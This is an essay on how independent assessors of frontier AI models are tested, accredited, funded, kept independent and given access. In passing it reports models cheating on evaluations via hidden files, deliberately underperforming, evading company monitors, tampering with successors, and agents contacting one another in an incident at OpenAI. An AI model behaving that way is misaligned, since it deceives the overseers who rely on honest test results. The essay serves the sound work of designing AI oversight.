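Assessor A reports 57%, which gives a z of −0.6, and passes. Assessor B reports 42%, which gives a z of −3.6, and fails because it would have told a developer that a dangerous model was much weaker than it was.

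Organisers of ordinary proficiency tests often have no independent reference value, so they use a consensus of the participants' results, such as the median. This would be a serious mistake when testing elicitation. If the other eight assessors had also reported 42%, the median would be 42%. B would pass comfortably, and A would fail with a z of +3 because it was better at elicitation.

A second part of the test checks whether assessors read their logs. The organiser gives them recorded attempts, including three that look like successes only because the model found the answer in a file left within its reach. The assessors have to identify all three. METR found similar behaviour in an unreleased OpenAI model, which repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by using hidden information, according to a Business Standard report citing Business Insider.

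An assessor that passes the test may still do worse on a real job. An ability that someone has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that nobody has yet worked out how to bring out, and the assessor may get less help than it did in the test. In 2023 Anthropic commissioned an audit from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that Anthropic later realised the auditors would have been more likely to find worrying behaviour with more information in advance.

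### What governments have compared so far

The closest existing counterpart is a series of joint testing exercises by a group of government institutes, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

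The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given. They concluded that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. A gap between two assessors' scores may therefore come from their settings rather than their skill, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank them.

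Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025 on whether safeguards work in different languages. Participants ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader. The exercise has a weakness as a comparison of laboratories, because different teams handled different languages. If the Korean and French results differ, the cause could be the model, the translation or the graders.

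A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models, and focused on problems with testing methods rather than on the models' abilities.

None of the three exercises was a proficiency test. The institutes were trying to improve their methods, not grade one another, and they had no independent reference value. Only the cybersecurity work dealt with anything close to catastrophic risk. The exercises show that government laboratories can share tasks and compare results. In 2026 the Network also completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators, which should remove some of the accidental differences. An obvious next step would be to give every institute the same frozen model and the same sealed tasks, and publish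 the spread of their scores.

### Recognition across borders

Under a mutual recognition arrangement, accreditation bodies in different countries treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Without one, a laboratory in London might need a second accreditation for the same work before its reports were accepted in Tokyo. Before an accreditation body can join, examiners from other countries' accreditation bodies watch it at work and confirm that it follows ISO/IEC 17011, and they repeat the check periodically. For decades, ILAC ran the global arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran the one for certifiers. The two organisations have been merging.

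For frontier AI the saving could be large, because so few organisations do the work and each repeated assessment takes up specialists' time. But the arrangements cover only competence. They don't oblige a government to accept the same threshold for a dangerous model, and a law can still require a local assessor. Designation under a separate state scheme, such as California's for independent verification organisations, isn't automatically recognised elsewhere either. If an assessor's biological tests draw on classified information, foreign examiners may not be able to watch the accreditation body assess that assessor, and other countries would have to take the accreditation on trust.

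Groves and colleagues suggest reciprocal recognition of individual auditors' certificates, but leave open whether, for example, a person certified to check compliance with Colorado's AI law could also check compliance with the EU's AI Act.

### Certifying people

Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees said the work requires three kinds of knowledge: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. They generally agreed that one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred teams of specialists. This is a reason to accredit organisations before individuals, and the reason is stronger for catastrophic risk, where a team may also need a virologist or someone who has attacked real networks.

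Nearly all of them still saw some benefit in accreditation or certification. They disagreed about who should award certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. This is partly why most wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to back the certificates. BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which Brown helped to found, announced plans in 2023 for a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. Groves and colleagues mention only the association's training and codes of conduct in their 2025 survey of such schemes.

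A certificate may be weak evidence of ability. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" and that it was hard to know which ones implied any capability. People with years of experience have little reason to sit an exam, so holding a certificate could even become a sign of inexperience. Certificates can also go out of date. One practitioner estimated that methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that guess is even roughly right, somebody who qualified on chatbots would have to relearn most of the job.

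*Going pro?* recommends modular tracks, so that a certificate states a speciality. This seems essential for catastrophic risk. Groves and colleagues worry that an auditor might assume a general certificate is enough for a specialised field and wrongly declare a system safe. In biology, that mistake could help a dangerous model reach the public.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* sets out what a professional body would have to do to deserve confidence. The body should publish its membership criteria, vet applicants and keep an up-to-date public list of members. The bodies that oversee the profession should regularly test members' competence against a shared framework of skills and require them to keep training. They also need procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, and should publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. The final sanction should be removal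 from the register. Members should carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies.

Partnership on AI asks associations only to consider requiring that members' agreements let the association see client information when it investigates their work. Frontier developers are likely to resist this condition. Without such access, an investigator could not tell whether an auditor had overlooked a dangerous result or had never received it. But the access would let another group of outsiders see unreleased models and test results, so the association would need security as good as the assessor's.

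### How many assessors there are

Estimates of the size of the field vary widely because they count different things. Groves and colleagues cite a figure of more than 500 companies selling AI assurance goods and services in the United Kingdom, about 80 of them specialists. Those 80 could include companies that check hiring software for bias. Andrew Freedman's estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide is a better guide to how many independently test model safety, and only some of those can test for catastrophic risks.

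Even the best-known assessors are small. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in the spring of 2026, and Business Standard later put its staff at around 35. METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. In 2024 a project that METR shared with the research organisation RAND received about $38 million, of which about $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) told donors that the organisation's three main lines of work could each use around $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, nearly five times that $15 million.

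METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent, not money. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that rate, and ignoring all other costs, $71 million would pay for about 140 years of one researcher's work. But people who can evaluate frontier models can usually also get jobs building them. METR has still made some hires, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions new researchers from top PhD programmes and infrastructure contractors who took permanent jobs between March and June.

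Many of these people will work on embedded assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team will be six people working for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will spend those two person-years assessing four claims about whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers.

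METR has six researchers, roughly a sixth of its staff, at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right if the aim is to review the whole company. But a small team can usefully examine a few well-chosen claims, as Apollo intends to do, provided it clearly reports what it did not examine.

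There are still too few assessors to cover the whole industry. A permanent team of six for each of the twelve companies with a published safety framework would require 72 people, about twice METR's entire staff.

Accreditation probably wouldn't make the shortage much worse. If three specialists took two weeks to examine each of 36 assessors, a yearly round would take 216 specialist-weeks, or about five full-time jobs. It would be harder to find examiners who don't work for a competitor of the applicant, and in a field this small most of them would have to come from the government institutes.

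## Independence: who chooses and pays the assessor

An accredited assessor may know how to test a model and still have reasons to be lenient with the developer. It can usually do this without lying. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of 50 cyberattack tasks. The model being tested clearly solves nine, and it solves a tenth only after a tester restarts a crashed server. If the assessor counts the tenth, the score is 20% and the developer has to postpone the release to add the safeguards; otherwise, the score is 18% and the release goes ahead.

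An assessment involves dozens of choices that an honest tester could defend either way, including how many days to spend on elicitation and whether to write "we found no evidence" or "we could not rule it out". If they all favor the developer, the report will mislead its readers even though every sentence in it is true, and the assessor may not notice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that Max Bazerman and others have suggested auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

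### Where the pressure comes from

Fees are the most familiar source of conflicts of interest. An assessor that works for a developer usually hopes for more work from it, so a harsh report can cost the assessor money even if the contract doesn't tie its fee to the findings. NPR reported that outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. Share ownership can also make an assessor too lenient, whether its staff own part of the developer or the developer owns part of the assessor. If a rival developer owns part of the assessor, the assessor may instead be too harsh. Testers may also be lenient toward a developer that could later employ them.

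Nonprofit assessors that refuse fees still need donors, some of whom have money in AI companies. They also need access to models, and this may be the strongest pressure on them, because an organisation that exists to study frontier models has little to study if developers stop granting access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

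Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

### What AEF-1 requires

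The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the field's main attempt to deal with these pressures. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published the standard on 4 December 2025. Evaluators can fill in the accompanying checklist and publish it with their results. AEF-1 is voluntary, whereas California's AB 1405 puts independence rules for AI auditors into law.

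The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes four provisions that bear directly on independence:

- Section 2.2 covers control. Its condition is that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is normally the developer.
- Section 2.4 covers disclosure in general. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
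- Section 2.4(3) covers ownership. An evaluator has to disclose an equity stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in it.
- Section 2.4(5) covers employment. Evaluators have to answer whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Section 2.2 sets a condition that an evaluator can fail. Section 2.4 is weaker, because an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest can satisfy it by reporting the conflict. Readers then know to discount the findings but cannot tell by how much.

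The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), names three early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio refers to it in its principles. All three helped write it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the authors. Adoption by an assessor that did not help draft AEF-1, or by a developer that required it in its contracts, would be better evidence that the standard is spreading.

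Outsiders have trouble checking whether anyone complies with AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were confidential, so it had to judge independence from public signs. The paper also found that the standard fitted some of the projects imperfectly, because it was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems.

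The Forum's September 2026 letter is stricter than AEF-1 in some respects. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with frontier developers. They would rule out any payment that depends on the findings, and they want funding to continue after an unflattering report.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) examined who funds and staffs the Forum's twelve member organisations. Bak-Coleman found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up or support evaluators, and that staff move between all three. The head of one member, Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and then worked for a charity that funds AI safety work. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose donors give heavily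 to work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that other critics had already attacked evaluators for their closeness to the movement.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the companies' inspectors. He judges METR by its own policy, under which staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He anticipates the defense that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the structure would still damage public trust, whatever the individuals intend.

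People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a second article arguing that the standard is full of loopholes. He makes five main criticisms, and AEF-1's wording supports some of them better than others.

He is right about **recent employment**. The question in section 2.4(5) covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or is discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to a METR researcher who, after leaving OpenAI, worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. He also criticises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered "No" to the employment question although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic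 about a job. But his source for the talks is METR's own disclosure section. The general duty in section 2.4 therefore seems to have led METR to disclose the talks even though the specific question did not cover them, but that duty depends on evaluators volunteering information nobody has asked for. A question about employment in the past four years and any current job talks would be easy to add.

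The text of AEF-1 also supports Bak-Coleman's point about competitor control. Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but does not mention its rivals, so Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator of OpenAI as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. They also do not show whether Anthropic still holds its shares. The signatories of the Forum's own letter want no frontier developer to own or govern an embedded evaluator, and the Forum could close the gap by copying that condition into AEF-1.

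On **family ties**, he imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before assessing it, and argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch this. The general duty in section 2.4 arguably requires disclosure, since a sister's shares are still a potential conflict of interest, but it lets the conflicted person decide whether the conflict is relevant. Friendships are even harder to handle. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, since an accountant generally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated.

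**Donors' stakes** raise the same issue, though a donor's influence is less direct than a client's because it depends on the donor caring about the result and the evaluator knowing that. A donor's shares in a developer don't give the developer control of the evaluator, so section 2.2 does not obviously apply, and Bak-Coleman concludes that such stakes can stay undisclosed. But the general duty might cover a large stake, and naming the donors who hold large stakes would put very little burden on an evaluator and let readers judge for themselves.

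The criticism about future access is the most serious, and better drafting would not resolve it. Every assessor that hopes to work with a developer again has this conflict, so every report would contain the same disclosure and readers would learn nothing from it. The remedy has to come from the contract or from a third party. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on access rights before a review begins, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict access if the findings are unfavorable. The developer could still choose a different assessor the next year. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but a company can let an agreement expire without giving a reason, and an assessor would struggle to prove that the reason was retaliation.

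Bak-Coleman documents ties and gaps in wording but does not identify a finding that they changed. That would require a trustworthy second measurement of the same thing. Economists obtained such a measurement in India.

### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. In interviews before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost.

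Auditors in Gujarat worked in teams of four, and each team had to meet technical standards and renew its certificate with the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Many people propose certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion for AI auditors too, but these measures had failed in Gujarat.

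Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region they randomly put half the plants into a group with new rules:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
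- Independent technical agencies repeated some of the measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of such a back-check, but not when it would happen.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings came to the back-checks.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced back-checks at a random sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

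Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, the share of such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Readings reported by auditors in the control group averaged 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the new rules closed between 50% and 70% of that gap.

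Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest people. The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

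### What carries over to frontier AI

The arrangement that failed in Gujarat is a familiar one, in which the company being audited picks the auditor, pays it and receives its report. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt the work of qualified auditors, and that the same auditors will do better under different rules. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in important ways.

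The most obvious difference is the number of clients. A Gujarat team that lost one of its 15 plants lost about 7% of its work, whereas an assessor that lost one of three developers would lose a third. Back-checks also deter less in a small market. If each plant or report had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team that cheated at all 15 plants would face a 96% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8^15), while an assessor that slanted three reports a year would face only 49%. Raising that to 96% would require re-checking about two thirds of all assessments, using specialists who are already scarce.

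A shortage of assessors has one advantage. If only two organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a developer that drops one of them after a critical report will find it hard to hide the reason. A plant in Gujarat had more auditors to choose from and could change them without anyone noticing.

A back-check also needs something stable to measure. An agency can return to a chimney two weeks later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. A second team could still re-grade a random sample of the first team's logs, or repeat some of the tests on a frozen copy of the model. Either check would catch careless or generous scoring, but would be much less useful for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

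The last difference is that the audits in Gujarat had legal force. A plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity, and the regulator punished the worst polluters harshly. A developer that takes part voluntarily can refuse an assessor it dislikes, and random assignment would do little to protect independence if the developer could keep refusing until it got an assessor it liked.

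### Four ways to pay

In an interview with CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" That question has four main answers, but whoever chooses the assessor can also exert pressure.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the assessor | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | None | Fees, repeat work and future access |
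| Philanthropy | The developer and the assessor, by agreement | Fees from the developer | Donors' interests and future access |
| A pooled levy on developers | Whoever runs the fund | The link between one report and one fee | The industry's shared interest in lenient assessors |
| The state, which also assigns | A public body | Fees and shopping for a lenient assessor | Politics and public budgets |

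When the developer pays the assessor, the contract can limit the harm to the assessor's independence. A fixed fee paid in advance for several years gives the assessor less to lose from any one report. After problems at credit rating agencies, New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 that required the agencies' clients to pay up front. But the assessor may still want to please whoever decides whether to renew the contract.

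Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far. It lets assessors turn down developers' money, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. Donors may also want particular results. Bak-Coleman worries about donors who have invested in AI companies, but a donor motivated by fear of AI might prefer an alarming report, and a rule against such investments would not address that bias.

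The same article proposes a common AI Assessment Fund that frontier developers would pay into. The amounts would be manageable. A permanent team of six at each of the twelve companies with a safety framework would cost $36 million a year, or $3 million per company, assuming $500,000 a person, which is close to the highest salary METR has advertised. For a company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.6% of revenue. Computing and overheads might double the cost.

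The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum convene the fund's founding members and provide its first money. This is a poor choice if the Forum also selects the assessors, since its members are the companies under assessment. No single developer could punish an assessor for an unfavorable report, but together they could still prefer assessors who rarely write one. A levy works better if the law requires it and someone outside the industry spends the money.

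State assignment comes closest to the rules that worked in Gujarat, and an expert panel in California has advised the state to assign assessors. But assignment by the state makes political pressure more dangerous, because a government that wants its national companies to win could cut the budget or steer work away from strict assessors.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes combining a levy with assignment by the state. Congress would create a clearinghouse, under direct government oversight, to accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, including support for new auditing firms that want to enter the market. The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, would decide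 which auditor examines which developer.

Garcia and Siegel Singh contrast AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply vouch for their own products. They are right that AI developers normally pick their private assessors. But government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, so they overstate the contrast when they write that AI safety claims rely entirely on developers' own tests or on vendors the developers select.

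Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the technical work and the government to supervise them, rather than have a federal agency do the audits itself. They expect two Supreme Court decisions to leave agencies with less expertise and more exposed to party politics. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

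This reasoning also counts against their proposed clearinghouse, because a president who can put pressure on an agency that tests models can also put pressure on a clearinghouse that picks the testers. A random draw from a published list would be harder to manipulate than case-by-case matching. The clearinghouse would also need to publish the conflicts of interest that excluded anyone and the result of every draw.

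The list might be short. Suppose, for illustration, that six firms hold an accreditation in biology. Two employ people who recently left the developer, a rival has invested in a third, and all of a fourth's staff are busy at another company. That leaves two firms in the draw, and the developer may have a good idea which of them will be tougher. The plan needs the money for new entrants because assignment can't do much until there are enough independent auditors.

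The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and the companies that join may be those with the least to hide. Congress would have to offer something valuable for joining or make the system compulsory. Like the Gujarat experiment, the proposal uses random or neutral assignment and central funding, but its four main recommendations don't specify back-checks or paying auditors for accuracy. Government oversight of the auditing firms could include both. Without them, the clearinghouse might remove auditors' reason to please a developer but give them little reason to work hard.

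### Freedman and Scholl on licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman of Fathom favours a market instead. Scholl describes his plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check compliance. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from an IVO and would receive partial protection from some lawsuits in return. IVOs would compete for developers, which would give them a reason to invent better tests, and an IVO that fails to uphold the government's standards could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about a model from the political choices about what to do with them.

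Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, points out that an IVO in Fathom's version could do little to a developer except stop working with it and lose the income.

Scholl doubts that anything would insulate the facts from politics. He notes that vaccines remain a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe. This is true, but it applies equally to tests by a government or a university. His economic argument is specifically against IVOs.

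Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. Agencies lost business immediately if they were strict, while the penalties for leniency followed roughly a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival. Scholl expects IVOs to respond the same way, by quickly and cheaply offering the least demanding test the government allows.

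Duflo and colleagues cite research that supports his account of the credit rating agencies. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the team closer to its business side.

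Buyers could have less reason to want strict assessors in AI than in finance. Someone who buys a bond loses money if the rating is wrong, so bond buyers had at least some reason to want strict raters. A company that buys an AI model would suffer only a small part of the harm if the model helped a stranger make a weapon, and Scholl suspects that some customers would see a lenient IVO as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. The legal protection adds to the danger because a weak certificate could shield a developer from claims by the people it harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

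Freedman can answer that an IVO could lose its licence. That threat works only if the government is willing to carry it out, and Scholl observes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. With only a handful of organisations able to assess catastrophic risk, a regulator would be even more reluctant to close one. Freedman also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, in a personal capacity, so he presumably accepts that evaluators should not depend on a developer's goodwill for their funding. But the letter concerns embedded evaluators, and an IVO that competes for clients would, by design, depend on those clients.

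Scholl argues that random assignment, the usual remedy, would destroy the competition that is supposed to make Freedman's plan work. He goes too far. Random assignment would stop IVOs from competing to please developers, but a public body could still give more work to those that do best in back-checks and blind proficiency tests. With three IVOs, the most accurate might get half the assignments and the least accurate a fifth. IVOs would then have a reason to improve their methods, as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to measure properly once their pay depended on it.

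This would work better for some risks than for others. A proficiency test can use a hidden hacking ability as its answer key. But nobody has a comparable key for the chance that a model will escape human control, so a regulator would have little basis for deciding which IVO deserved more work on that risk.

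## Access to models, records and staff

Even an independent assessor can examine only what the developer gives it access to, and how much access it needs depends on the claim it is assessing. For example, a developer might claim that none of its models has tried to evade the company's monitoring while doing internal work. An assessor with an ordinary customer account could not check this by questioning the public model, because the evidence is in the company's own logs.

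### What each kind of access makes checkable

| Access | Claims an assessor can check with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product on sale refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Model without safeguards | The model can't complete a dangerous task | Whether it is holding back |
| Internal reasoning | The model did not knowingly cheat or play down its ability | Reasoning that it does not write out |
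| Weights and checkpoints | The model has no hidden ability, or a bad habit appeared only at a late stage of training | Why training produced the habit |
| Training data and code | Training did not reward the habit or coach the model for the test | How the company uses the finished model |
| Logs of internal use | Models have behaved at work inside the company, and its monitors catch those that don't | Incidents that nobody recorded |
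| Staff and board | The company follows its own procedures, and warnings reach the people who decide | Whatever people are unwilling to say |

METR (2026) had access at about the middle level of this table when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding software and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. With both versions, an assessor can tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. The raw chain of thought can reveal that a model may be failing on purpose. For example, failing a hacking task is weak evidence that a model is harmless if it has just written that it should not look too capable.

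*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the last copy of a model saved during training, come too late. A developer may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could use that time to tamper with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The paper adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

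That last claim is only partly convincing. The agents in the incident ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published its evaluation of the finished GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks before the experiments began. Earlier testing might have helped, but testing on separate software tasks would probably not have revealed what agents would do once they found a way to contact one another. The incident better supports Apollo's point about procedures. Apollo also wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it gains if people accept the argument. OpenAI points out that it has given outsiders early checkpoints since GPT-4.

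Training data matters because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a test for whether a model resists being shut down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, he thinks outsiders need training data and evaluation logs to find out whether a developer trained its model to do well on that test.

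Logs of internal use are the only direct evidence for the claim at the start of this section, but a small sample will probably miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to get round its monitors in one task out of 10,000, an assessor who reads 1,300 randomly chosen logs has an 88% chance of seeing no attempts (0.9999^1,300). The assessor would need about 30,000 logs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume random selection, so they don't apply if the developer picks the logs, however many it provides.

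### The risks of access and the Access–Risk Matrix

Every kind of access in the table also exposes something the developer has good reason to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, is the fullest treatment of this problem. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, assessors and cybersecurity firms. Google supported the project.

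An assessor's access to a model can be sorted into three levels. With black-box access, an assessor can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each word or the raw chain of thought, and perhaps the ability to train the model further. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and full documentation of how the developer built the model.

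They then name seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities, for instance by training a copy on its answers
- manipulation of the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the work has ended

Any of these could end with somebody using the model as a weapon.

The Access–Risk Matrix gives a rough severity rating for each pairing of an access type with one of these risks. The mitigations are grouped by risk. Each is technical, procedural or contractual, and is the responsibility of the developer, the assessor or both. A user of the matrix starts with the access an assessor has requested, finds which risks are serious for it, and looks up the mitigations for those risks.

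An assessor may want to train a model further to see whether it has a hidden ability, which creates obvious risks of theft and manipulation. Several controls could reduce these risks (the examples here are invented). The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let the assessor submit training jobs to them, a technical control. The assessor could name the two people allowed to submit jobs, a procedural control. The contract could end their access on a fixed date. An assessor that only sends questions needs far less protection, although the thieves who took one of METR's keys in March would have gained much more if it had given them access to a model without safeguards.

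The ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues expect to revise them. A matrix of this kind is also biased towards refusing access, because it rates the danger of opening a system but not the danger of leaving a claim unchecked. A cautious company lawyer could cite it to refuse almost any request for access. Its types of access cover models, data and infrastructure, but it has no separate entry for conversations with staff or for logs of a company's own use of its models, the two things outsiders have since pushed hardest for.

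### Six days at OpenAI

The first real trial of deep access came after the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what its agents had done and why. They describe their working conditions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

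OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to settle these questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, both problems would have remained in the published findings.

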